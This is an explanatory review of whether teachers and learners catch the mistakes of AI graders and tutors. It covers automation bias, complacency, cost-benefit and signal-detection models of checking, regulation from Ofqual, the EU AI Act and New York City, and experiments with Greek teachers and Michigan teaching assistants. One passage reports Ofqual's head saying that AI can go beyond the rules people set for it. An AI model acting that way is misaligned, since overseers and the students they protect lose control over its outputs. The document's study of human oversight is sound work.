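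Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may learn to give up sooner when they rarely find anything, or their minds may wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare or common targets. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

If the effect extends to marking, a teacher will catch a smaller share of an AI grader's errors as the grader improves. For example, she might catch 80% of the errors when 20% of the marks are wrong, but only 60% when 1% are wrong. The effect may not extend to marking, though, because following an argument through three pages is a different kind of task from searching a picture for a hammer, which takes a second or two.

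### How attention connects complacency and automation bias

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Their model is a loop, which can be applied to a teacher who reviews proposed marks.

1. The teacher starts with some tendency to rely on the grader. It depends on the software (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much of the task it does), on her own attitude to technology, and on her circumstances, especially her workload.
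2. When other work competes for her attention, this tendency draws her attention away from the essay. She may not open it, or she may read it without taking in the parts that contradict the mark.
3. She then knows less about how the grader reached its mark and whether the mark fits the essay.
4. If the mark is right, nothing bad happens and she has saved time, so her tendency to rely on the grader grows. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because carelessness keeps going unpunished.
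5. If the mark is wrong, she makes an error of omission or commission. If she finds out, she trusts the grader less and checks more.

The model fits the experiments well. It explains why complacency in the gauge experiment took time to develop and appeared only when people had competing tasks. It also explains how the students in Skitka's experiment could follow an instruction that a gauge on the same screen contradicted. But the model contains no numbers, so it can't predict how much less a teacher will check after a term of correct marks.

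The attention-based explanation is less convincing when a teacher reads an essay carefully and still shifts her mark towards the software's, because she may have averaged the two marks. Parasuraman and Manzey could say that she paid too little attention to the evidence for her own mark, but that stretches the idea of attention.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. A person with several tasks can't watch every display at once, so she should check each one as often as the likelihood and seriousness of a failure justify. Even if she does this perfectly, she will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that.

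The gauge experiment is partly open to this objection. The researchers told participants to supervise the computer, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. People who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. But the varying group had the same instructions and caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at anything else. The constant group could probably have done the same, so they probably checked the gauges too rarely.

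To find the best rate for marking, we can compare what a check costs with what it saves. Let p be the chance that a proposed mark is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With a check, the teacher pays c, and an error still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss is c + p(1 − d)L. The check pays if this is less than pL, which simplifies to

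p × d × L > c

Suppose that 5% of marks are wrong, that a check finds 80% of errors, that an error left standing costs 120 minutes, and that a check takes three minutes. These numbers are only illustrative. The 120 minutes include everybody's losses, such as the time a student spends revising the wrong topic and the time someone later spends sorting out the mark. A check is then worth

0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes

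which is more than the three minutes it takes, so the teacher should check every mark.

But most of the loss falls on other people, and the teacher may never hear about it. If only one error in ten comes back to her, a three-minute check seems to save her just 0.48 minutes, and after a few weeks she is likely to stop checking. With these numbers, checking would seem worthwhile to her only if more than five errors in eight came back. She is complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because the best rate of checking takes the student's losses into account. Yet she is responding sensibly to the losses that reach her, and may be neither lazy nor too trusting.

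By the same inequality, skipping checks is reasonable once the error rate falls below about 3.1%, if the other numbers stay the same. At 2%, a check saves an average of 1.9 minutes, which is less than it takes, so a teacher could reasonably skip it. It would be complacent to do so on a placement test, where an error might waste 300 minutes or more.

A learner who uses an AI tutor bears the loss from a wrong hint herself, but she is bad at recognising one. Suppose 5% of hints are wrong, a wrong hint loses her 120 minutes, and she spots only one in ten when she checks. A three-minute check then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 120 = 0.6 minutes, so even a learner who cared a great deal about getting the mathematics right would have little reason to make it.

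The formula leaves out the chance that a tired teacher will change a correct mark to a wrong one. It also treats p and d as independent, although the experiments on rare targets suggest that people detect a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If a better grader reduced p from 5% to 1% and the teacher's detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the value of a check would drop from 4.8 minutes to 0.72. Finally, the formula leaves out what the teacher learns about the grader's error rate from a check that finds nothing, which matters most at the start, when she knows least about the software.

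### How a clean record misleads

A teacher can apply the inequality only if she knows the error rate, and her own experience gives her a poor estimate of it. Imagined as an example, an AI grader gives 2% of scripts the wrong mark, and its errors fall at random. If 100 teachers each checked 50 of its scripts perfectly, about 36 would find no errors (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), about 37 would find one, and the rest would find two or more.

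Those 36 teachers have good reason to think well of the grader, but they could have seen the same results from a much worse one. At a 5% error rate, about one teacher in thirteen would find no errors in 50 scripts. In the earlier example, a 5% error rate was high enough to make every check worthwhile.

Teachers miss some errors when they check, which makes a clean record even more likely. If each teacher finds 80% of the errors in the scripts she checks, her chance of finding none in 50 scripts rises from 36% to about 45%. Errors may also cluster, so a grader that misjudges only essays with an unusual structure could look flawless to a teacher whose students all followed the same plan.

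Teachers who underestimate an AI grader are more likely to discover their mistake than teachers who overestimate it. A teacher who happens to find three errors in her first 50 scripts will overestimate the error rate, but she will probably keep checking and find that the grader is better than she thought. A teacher who happens to find none may stop checking, and then she gets no further evidence. Over time, more teachers in a staff room will therefore tend to overestimate the grader than underestimate it.

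### Late or missing feedback

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people regain their caution when they discover an error. But a teacher who confirms a wrong mark from an AI grader may not hear about it until weeks later, when she no longer remembers whether she read the essay, or may never hear about it. She therefore experiences almost every mark she confirms, right or wrong, as saved time, and rarely discovers an error that would restore her caution.

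The feedback teachers do get is probably one-sided, because students have a reason to complain about a mark that is two points too low but not about one that is two points too high. A teacher who relies on complaints may therefore learn that the grader sometimes marks too low and never find out that it marks too high just as often.

A lack of feedback does not always make people miss more, though. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls. With feedback after every answer, they missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, rarity did not reliably change how many they missed, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, found much the same pattern. Cox suggests that people with feedback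 learn how rare the targets are and become reluctant to report one, while people without it may suspect that they are missing some.

This seems to conflict with the gauge experiment, in which people missed many failures even though they apparently weren't told about their misses. The difference may be that a participant in a search experiment has to look at every picture and give an answer, so she decides only how readily to say yes. A person monitoring gauges, or a teacher with a list of proposed marks, first decides whether to look at all. Missing feedback could plausibly make a teacher open fewer essays and change more correct marks in the ones she does open. She would then rely too much on the grader for the essays she skips and too little for some of those she checks.

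*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments that used feedback to make people more alert. People first did a short block of searches with many targets and feedback on each answer. In the blocks that followed, they were more willing to report targets, even though targets had become rare again. Training reviewers on batches with many known errors follows a similar idea.

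### Findings that still need testing in schools

None of the experiments in this section used teachers or student work. The evidence on rare targets extends furthest beyond the laboratory, because it includes studies of radiologists and airport screeners. But these professionals search images for objects, and it is unclear whether the effect holds when people check for flawed judgements about an argument. Researchers could test this by giving teachers essays with proposed marks, varying the share of wrong marks from, say, 20% to 1%, and measuring what share of the errors the teachers catch.

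The gauge experiment lasted two hours in total, and even its more reliable computer missed one fault in eight. A school might use a much more accurate grader for years. Teachers could become more complacent over that time, or an occasional embarrassing mistake could keep them alert. Nobody seems to have compared teachers who review marks from a consistently accurate grader with teachers whose grader varies in accuracy. Nor does anyone seem to have compared teachers who review marks in a quiet hour with teachers who do it between other jobs. The second comparison would be cheap to run, and the laboratory result suggests the difference could be large.

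Bainbridge's argument about lost skill would take the longest to test. Researchers would have to follow new teachers for several years, with some marking by hand and others mainly confirming marks proposed by AI, and then ask both groups to mark the same essays without software. Until someone does this, schools can't know whether reviewing AI marks maintains teachers' judgement or gradually weakens it.

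## Four views on how much people should check

Schools and regulators have had to make rules about checking AI before anyone has run these studies. Their rules reflect four views. Some want a person to review every output that has consequences for a student. Some would let software comment on student work but never mark it. Others think people should check less where measurements show the machine is at least as accurate as they are. And some doubt that individual reviewers can stay vigilant, so they would monitor the whole process by sampling and measurement. The views overlap, and many institutions hold parts of more than one.

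### A person should review every consequential output

The case for reviewing everything is about responsibility as well as accuracy. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), two staff members at Ofqual, the English exam regulator, describe qualifications as a "social contract". Students work for years on the understanding that a trained examiner will judge their exams and that they can challenge the result. If they do challenge it, somebody has to explain the mark. A language model can produce an explanation, but *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026) cites research which found that GPT-4's stated reasons for a mark may not reflect how it arrived at the mark. Having an examiner read the essay is therefore useful even when they agree with the software, because a person can then defend the mark.

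The argument from accuracy is that AI makes mistakes, an objection that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, put to MPs. In the July 2026 speech that Dyson reports, he added that AI reflects biases and can go beyond the rules people set for it, particularly in cases that nobody anticipated.

In England, Ofqual told all exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its regulations, according to its policy paper on AI (Ofqual, 2024). The regulations require human judgement in marking. They define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Ofqual also chose to be cautious because about 240 organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year, and students need them for jobs and further study. Ofqual updated the paper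 in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", according to its notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The ban on sole marking does not specify how closely a person must check the marks. It is unclear whether an examiner who confirmed a hundred proposed marks in a minute would comply. Williamson, a research fellow at Ofqual, says a key question for regulators is how much human involvement is enough.

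The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists education among its high-risk uses. The list covers software that evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's further learning. This includes AI graders and probably AI tutors that use a student's answers to choose the next lesson. It would not normally include a general chatbot that a student opens at home.

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students made about as many errors with on-screen reminders to verify each instruction as without them.

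Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. It requires separate human confirmation of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a person does not have to review every mark. A school could argue that closely monitoring an AI grader is enough. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved their start date for uses such as education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

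New York City has extended human supervision to AI tutors. *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) sets out a one-year ban on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, with exceptions for some students with disabilities and those learning English. High schools will try five approved programs, none of them chatbots, for at most 45 minutes a week "under direct teacher supervision". A teacher walking around the room can see whether students are working but can't read every hint they receive.

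Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, made human oversight a condition of the marking pilot it launched in 2025. Its report *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* says this proved harder than it sounds. The AI's feedback looked like a complete evaluation, which could steer educators who were supposed to review it critically. Some might also just glance at the work and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc didn't attribute this to laziness, because the institutions had joined the pilot to reduce their workload, and an educator who carefully reviews everything may wonder why she is using AI at all.

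*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI grader that had marked 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the grader's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. They might have felt differently with more time, but teachers with large classes also have deadlines.

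Universal review protects against errors only if reviewers catch a good share of the wrong marks. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on this, though a student would gain little from an examiner who takes responsibility for marks she hasn't really checked.

### The software should stop short of the mark

New York City doesn't allow teachers to use AI for grading, so it doesn't rely on them to review AI grades. Its March guidance for staff stresses human judgement of anything AI produces (New York City Public Schools, 2026). According to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*, the guidance encourages teachers to explore AI for planning lessons and drafting messages but prohibits it for grading, discipline and other key decisions about students. Education Week (2026) reports that the new rules for students in September left this guidance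 unchanged.

A proposed mark can't influence a teacher who never sees it, and she keeps a part in the decision, as Onnasch and her colleagues advised.

In *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), a University of Cambridge team similarly advises that a person should always decide the final mark on university essays, with AI as a "second pair of eyes". The team's OpRaise project tested three leading AI systems on more than 750 psychology essays, and they matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time. Under the team's proposal, a large gap between the person's mark and the AI's would prompt the university to look at the essay again. Ofqual also favours this arrangement and calls AI promising for training new examiners.

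A school could have an AI grader mark the same essays as a teacher, without seeing her marks, and then re-read every essay on which the two differ. If the teacher gets 10 of 100 essays wrong and the AI gets 15 wrong, with errors unrelated to hers, the school will re-read at least 8 or 9 of the 10 she got wrong, along with 13 or 14 she marked correctly. The marks become more accurate, but people do 122 readings instead of 100. The software will catch fewer errors if it learned from marks like hers and shares her habits.

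The EU's AI Act is more lenient about software that checks grades a teacher has already given than about software that proposes them. Software that only checks finished decisions for departures from a person's usual pattern can be exempt from the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The Act's introductory text gives the example of checking a teacher's grades against her usual grading pattern.

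Supporters of this view would also use AI for formative work. Jisc's *Formative First* argues that AI brings the most value there for the least risk. Students get comments while they can still act on them, and some institutions in the pilot used the time they saved to set extra practice exercises. Students also accepted AI more readily as a learning companion than as an assessor. Several institutions got different results when they ran the same piece of work through the software twice. Jisc replied that educators also differ from one another, and that many institutions already use moderation to even this out.

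Some of the researchers Williamson cites make the same distinction. Gerd Kortemeyer, for example, found that AI could give meaningful formative feedback on open-ended answers but might not be ready for high-stakes exams.

However, AI feedback may not be safer than AI marking. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026), a quality assurance manager at a London business school argues that feedback is one of the main ways students benefit from an instructor's expertise. If the instructor contributes little to it, students lose something they came to university for, even if every comment is correct. A wrong comment can also do more lasting harm than a wrong mark on the same exercise, because it can become a delayed error, as a wrong hint can. Jisc acknowledges that misleading feedback could harm learning and wants human oversight of formative work as well.

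Supporters of this view should expect fewer errors from teachers who mark an essay before seeing the AI's opinion than from teachers who start from the AI's proposed mark. They shouldn't expect marking itself to take less time.

### People should review less where the machine is more accurate

Human examiners also make mistakes, and they often disagree with each other. Exam boards monitor them by slipping in answers that senior examiners have already marked. In its 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics*, Ofqual used the results to estimate how often students receive the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would give them. The probability was about 0.96 for a mathematics qualification but only 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Many of these differences are small, because a single mark can change the grade of a student near a boundary. Even so, a machine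 could make some mistakes and still do as well as the examiners it would replace.

The e-Assessment Association, an industry group whose members include exam bodies and technology companies, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that AI should be judged on whether it can make assessment more accurate, consistent and fair. "The question therefore should never be whether AI is perfect," it says. It describes one project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to a person when it was less confident. The association doesn't say how often human markers agreed with the same benchmark, so we can't tell from the figure whether AI or human markers were better.

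Comparing a machine with a single examiner can also mislead. Suppose that two examiners each give the reference mark on 80% of answers, and are one mark too high on 10% and one mark too low on 10%. If their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 66% of answers. A grader that always gave the reference mark would agree with each examiner on only 80%, so a school that treated one examiner's marks as the truth would think the grader was wrong a fifth of the time. But a grader that had learned a bias both examiners share, such as giving long essays too much credit, might also agree with them often. For this reason, Williamson says that agreement with human marks is not enough, and that exam bodies also have to find out which features of an answer affect the machine's mark.

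The main argument for removing the reviewer is that she may make the results worse. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) includes Alex Moehring of Purdue University's description of an experiment in which professional judgement had this effect. Fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, although they could have matched it by copying its answer. Some overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring and his colleagues attribute most of this to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information.

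He also describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. The assessments improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

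A teacher could double-count evidence in the same way. Suppose she thinks an essay is equally likely to pass or fail until she reads its clear introduction, which raises her estimate of a pass to 70%. An AI grader also gives 70%, based on the same introduction. If she treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and becomes about 84% sure. But the grader's estimate adds no new evidence, so she should still be 70% sure.

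The cost-benefit formula in the last section left out the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct mark. To include it, keep p for the share of proposed marks that are wrong and d for the share of those that she corrects, and let f be the share of correct marks that she spoils. After her review, the share of wrong marks is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

so review makes the marks more accurate only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

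With some illustrative numbers, the limits are as follows.

| Proposed marks that are wrong | Wrong marks she corrects | Review does net harm if she spoils more than this share of correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 80% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.6% |

When a teacher checks the most accurate grader in the table, she adds more errors than she removes if she spoils one correct mark in a hundred, even though she corrects most of the grader's errors. But the table counts all errors equally, and a teacher who catches a few disastrous marks could be worth keeping even if she wrongly shifts many others by a point.

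Reviewing less also saves money. Texas's education agency expected automated scoring to save $15 million to $20 million a year, the Texas Tribune reported in 2024. But the savings shrink if an exam body has to prove that the grader is accurate. Williamson cites researchers who recommend checking an automated grader on every new exam, which requires people to mark a sample of answers to each new question. The researchers call this a "major hurdle". An English-language test that sets similar tasks all year can spread the cost over many candidates, but England's school exams rarely reuse or pre-test their questions. A teacher with a new worksheet has no evidence that the grader marks it accurately.

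The fact-checker result also may not apply to language models that mark essays. Moehring says that he and his colleagues studied classification algorithms, not generative AI. Their argument depends on confidence scores that match accuracy, so that a system reporting 95% confidence is right about 95% of the time. Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect their accuracy. If they don't, a school that sent teachers only the essays marked with low confidence would release wrong marks that had high confidence scores.

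The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that regulators hold AI in general to an "unrealistically high standard" of transparency, because nobody can see inside a person's head either. Jocelyn Maclure replied that this compares machines with isolated individuals. A court has procedures to counter the biases of any one judge, and an exam board has training, mark schemes and checks on its examiners. The e-Assessment Association cites the same kind of checks as proof that human markers are fallible. Maclure's argument doesn't rule out AI marking, but it does mean that AI should be compared with the whole human process, including its checks.

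If this view is right, a reviewer should add little accuracy, or even reduce it, when the AI is well tested and reports high confidence. A school could test this by comparing the marks before and after review with expert reference marks.

### Schools should monitor the process

Reviewing each mark works only if the person told to oversee the system can do so. In a 2024 paper that Faas and colleagues summarise, Sarah Sterz and her colleagues argued that a person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly to oversee a system effectively.

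A teacher who reviews 60 essays on a Sunday night may not meet all of these conditions. She has the power to intervene because she can change any mark before release. She knows the subject, though perhaps not the grader's typical mistakes. By the fiftieth essay, she may be too tired to concentrate and may care more about finishing than finding errors. A learner with an AI tutor has the power to intervene but usually lacks the knowledge.

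Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker (2025) looked more closely at how people detect errors. They proposed using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she reports an error (her response bias). The standard measure of sensitivity is

sensitivity = z(share of wrong marks she questions) − z(share of correct marks she questions)

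where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Two imaginary teachers who each review 1,000 proposed marks, of which 50 are wrong, show the difference.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks questioned | 80% (40 marks) | 50% (25 marks) |
| Correct marks questioned | 20% (190 marks) | 5% (about 48 marks) |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.64 |

Ana finds many more errors than Ben because she questions more marks, but she is hardly better at telling correct marks from wrong ones. If a head teacher urged Ben to be more vigilant, he might, like Ana, find 15 more errors but also question about 140 more correct marks. To improve his sensitivity, the school would have to give him something else, such as more time, better training or clearer evidence from the grader.

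Both papers show why a record that a teacher confirmed 1,000 marks is poor evidence that she oversaw them. To learn whether she did, a school would need to find out which marks were wrong, for example by having experts re-mark a random sample. Neither paper argues that sampling should replace review.

Williamson describes oversight organised around such measurements, in which experts would monitor the statistical properties of the machine's marks rather than check each answer. She illustrates this with the Duolingo English Test. She also recommends monitoring the human and AI parts of the process together. An AI grader that did well in a trial and competent reviewers could still produce poor results together if the reviewers stop reading. Under the international guidelines she adapts, exam bodies should document how they will review automated marking during and after each exam, and how they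 will handle errors.

Diffuse errors hardly change the average mark, so monitoring averages alone would miss them. Re-marking a sample could show roughly how many students had the wrong mark, but it would not identify most of them. Those students would still need a wider re-mark or an appeal, and an appeal helps only students who suspect an error.

Sampling also needs people who mark well. Williamson warns that replacing examiners with AI could reduce expertise throughout the education system, because many teachers learn about assessment by marking exams and take that knowledge back to their classrooms. Exam bodies would have to keep training examiners who rarely mark. Parents and students might not accept the arrangement. In Tes, Ofqual argues that regulators should give AI's potential to damage trust as much attention as its promise of efficiency.

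People who favour monitoring should expect reviewers to differ widely in the share of errors they catch, and that share to fall as errors become rarer. They should also expect samples to reveal problems that reviewers missed when they confirmed every mark.

### Where the views part

The view that a person should review everything depends more than the others on whether reviewers catch errors. If teachers correct most wrong marks and rarely change correct marks to wrong ones, this is the simplest policy and the easiest to explain to students. If they correct few wrong marks and introduce some errors, review takes time and can make the marks less accurate. Both rates have to be measured with the same teachers and the same AI grader, because a teacher like Ana, who also changes many correct marks, can have a high detection rate.

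For AI tutors, the dispute is about whether learners can recognise a wrong explanation. A teacher cannot approve every hint in time, and a ban on proposed marks does not affect hints. A school can reasonably let learners use a tutor for practice if they catch most of its errors. Otherwise, somebody else has to test the tutor beforehand and read samples of its conversations. The advice to start with formative work would then need to be reconsidered, because that is where learners use AI most and are supervised least.

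The views also differ on whether an error is visible in a single case. A teacher who reads one essay can see that the grader skipped a page, but not that it slightly undervalues original work or treats groups of students differently, because each mark looks defensible on its own. If most of the harm comes from patterns like these, even a perfectly attentive reviewer will miss it, and only measurements over many students will find it. Reading every essay is better protection if most of the harm comes from occasional large blunders, because a sample may include none of them.

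A careful design may still save time. Copeland gives the example of an instructor who sets a 1,500-word essay for 50 students and writes 200 words of feedback on each. She reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. Assuming for illustration that she reads 250 words a minute and composes 20, the reading takes five hours and the writing more than eight. She could read every essay and decide every mark herself, let the software draft the comments, and still avoid most of the writing.

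This is close to the approach that Jisc found successful in its pilot, where educators made notes on the work before they saw the AI's feedback. But she still has to read the drafts. In the Cambridge study, AI feedback was three to eight times as long as the examiners' comments unless the researchers limited its length. At those lengths, she would have 30,000 to 80,000 more words to read, which would take from two to more than five hours. She would save three to six hours overall, not counting the time she spends on corrections.

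## Whether teachers and human tutors catch the AI's mistakes

To measure how well people review AI marks, researchers need to know which marks are wrong. In one large experiment, they knew because they had chosen the wrong mark themselves. In most trials of real AI graders and tutors, researchers have recorded what reviewers accepted and changed. These records are easier to collect but show much less about how many errors reviewers missed.

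### A wrong mark with two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in her own subject, with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

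| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When teachers thought an overly harsh mark came from an AI rather than a colleague, they corrected less of the error. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error for marks labelled as a colleague's. For overly lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

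The raw difference in the harsh case is only 0.20 points, or about 14%. It rises to 0.26 when the researchers adjust for each teacher's subject and county, and to 0.30 when they add characteristics such as age and education. Such adjustments are normal in a randomised experiment, where they mainly remove noise, and all three numbers lie well inside the interval. But the 22% is calculated by dividing an adjusted difference by an unadjusted average, and it makes the effect sound larger than 0.20 to 0.30 points on a ten-point scale.

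The result for lenient marks is also less certain than "no difference" suggests, because its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, the researchers found a significant difference between the two versions when they analysed them together.

### The pull of any proposed mark

Teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but even when they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, they were still 1.38 points off on average. Keeping the proposed 5 would have left them three points off, so they removed a little over half of the error when they attributed it to a colleague and a little under half when they attributed it to an AI. The error that remained under the colleague label was about five to seven times as large as the effect of the AI label.

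Some of that error probably comes from anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. The experiment can't show how much, because no group marked the exercise without a proposed mark. Some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved unequal credit, and others may dislike giving anyone a 2. In comments at the end of the survey, some said they consider family circumstances or learning difficulties when they grade.

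Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the proposed mark, but the evidence they cite is that grades clustered at the "benchmark". Elsewhere in the article, that word means the fair mark, so a cluster there would show that teachers graded correctly.

Teachers left larger errors in the lenient marks than in the harsh ones under both labels. This could matter more to a school than who proposed the mark. A teacher who lowers a 5 to a 4 for work that deserves a 2 has noticed a problem but left two thirds of the error in place, and the student is unlikely to complain.

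### Which teachers deferred to the AI, and why

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's or doctorate (0.44), those who taught humanities (0.53) and those who felt confident with technology (0.49). It was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a first degree, those who taught science or mathematics and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues point out that early adopters of AI often come from the groups that deferred most, but warn that the uncertainty ranges of some groups overlap. An effect may be the same size in two groups even if it is significant in only one, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing a school's reviewers by age.

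To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked teachers to rate whoever had proposed the mark on five qualities: ability, good intentions, fairness, responsibility, and how understandable the reasoning was. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. For perceived ability, the calculation is

indirect effect = a × b

where a is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and b is how much a higher ability rating goes with a larger error in the teacher's mark. For harsh marks, the indirect effect through ability was 0.22 points, or 73% of the total, and through responsibility it was 0.14, or 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who gave a high rating for one quality tended to give high ratings for the others. For lenient marks, all five indirect effects were negative. Teachers thought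 less of the AI than of a colleague, and this went with correcting its generous marks more.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation for harsh marks seems to conflict with another of their results. They write that the AI label went with higher perceived ability, which led teachers to let the low mark stand. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If that is right, a (the AI label's effect on perceived ability) is negative, and the indirect effect can be positive only if b (the effect of perceived ability on error) is negative too. Teachers who thought the grader more able would then have made smaller errors, but the explanation implies they made larger ones. Goulas and colleagues don't explain how both statements can be true.

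Teachers also rated the AI after entering their marks, so someone who had just kept the AI's 5 might have rated the AI as capable, to be consistent with that choice. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. The evidence that the label affected marks is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it did.

The experiment measured deference, meaning how readily teachers overrule a mark when the evidence against it is in front of them, rather than vigilance. The researchers had already identified the correct answers, so teachers didn't have to read an argument or find a mistake. Each teacher judged only one exercise, in a survey that took a median of seven minutes, so complacency had no chance to develop. Goulas and colleagues expect experts who miss visible errors to miss subtle ones even more often. That is plausible, but a teacher who left the 5 unchanged may have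 seen the error and decided not to overrule the grader.

### Teaching assistants who approved 88% of the AI's judgements

Several trials with real AI output give a more favourable picture of human review. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in a University of Michigan introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students submitted a draft essay, received comments and revised it. Each teaching assistant had the AI's suggestions for only one of the two assignments.

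The system used the language model GPT-4o. For each of about 35 rubric criteria, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. The assistant could reverse the judgement and edit the comment. Students saw only the comments she chose to insert.

With the AI's suggestions, students improved their drafts by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 17 without them. They did no better on a later test of the same material, and the assistants saved no time. The same GPT-4o procedure that had judged the essays for the assistants also scored the drafts. If it misread a criterion, students might have gained points for following comments that reflected the misreading.

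The assistants approved 88.7% of the AI's judgements and changed the rest. In interviews, they said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's, and that the AI sometimes caught things they had missed. All had earned an A or A+ in the course, completed a semester of training in giving feedback and attended weekly meetings about the rubric.

They also said that the AI tended to be too strict, which they preferred to it being too lenient. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." She was describing an omission error. Her preference seems to conflict with the Greek result, in which teachers let harsh AI marks stand more often than harsh marks from a colleague. The difference may be that an assistant can check the claim that an essay never mentions substitutes by looking at the highlighted sentences, while a bare 5 out of 10 gives a teacher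 nothing specific to check.

### Why an acceptance rate is not a detection rate

The assistants' 88.7% approval rate alone supports neither the AI's accuracy nor the importance of human oversight, because assistants can approve that share of judgements whether they review them well or badly. Lu and colleagues cite the rate in support of the AI's accuracy. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* presents the remaining judgements, which the assistants corrected, as a sign of how important human oversight is.

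With p, d and f again standing for the share of judgements that are wrong, the share of those that the reviewer corrects and the share of correct ones that she spoils,

share changed = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The software's log gives only the left-hand side. The table shows four imaginary groups of assistants. Each group reviews 1,000 judgements, approves 887 and changes 113.

| Judgements the AI gets wrong | Wrong ones corrected | Correct ones spoiled | Detection rate | Wrong after review |
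|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 113 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 154 | 113 | 0 | 73% | 41 |
| 300 | 113 | 0 | 38% | 187 |
| 154 | 17 | 96 | 11% | 233 |

A head of department who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell the first group, which reviews perfectly, from the last group, which changes judgements at random and makes the results worse.

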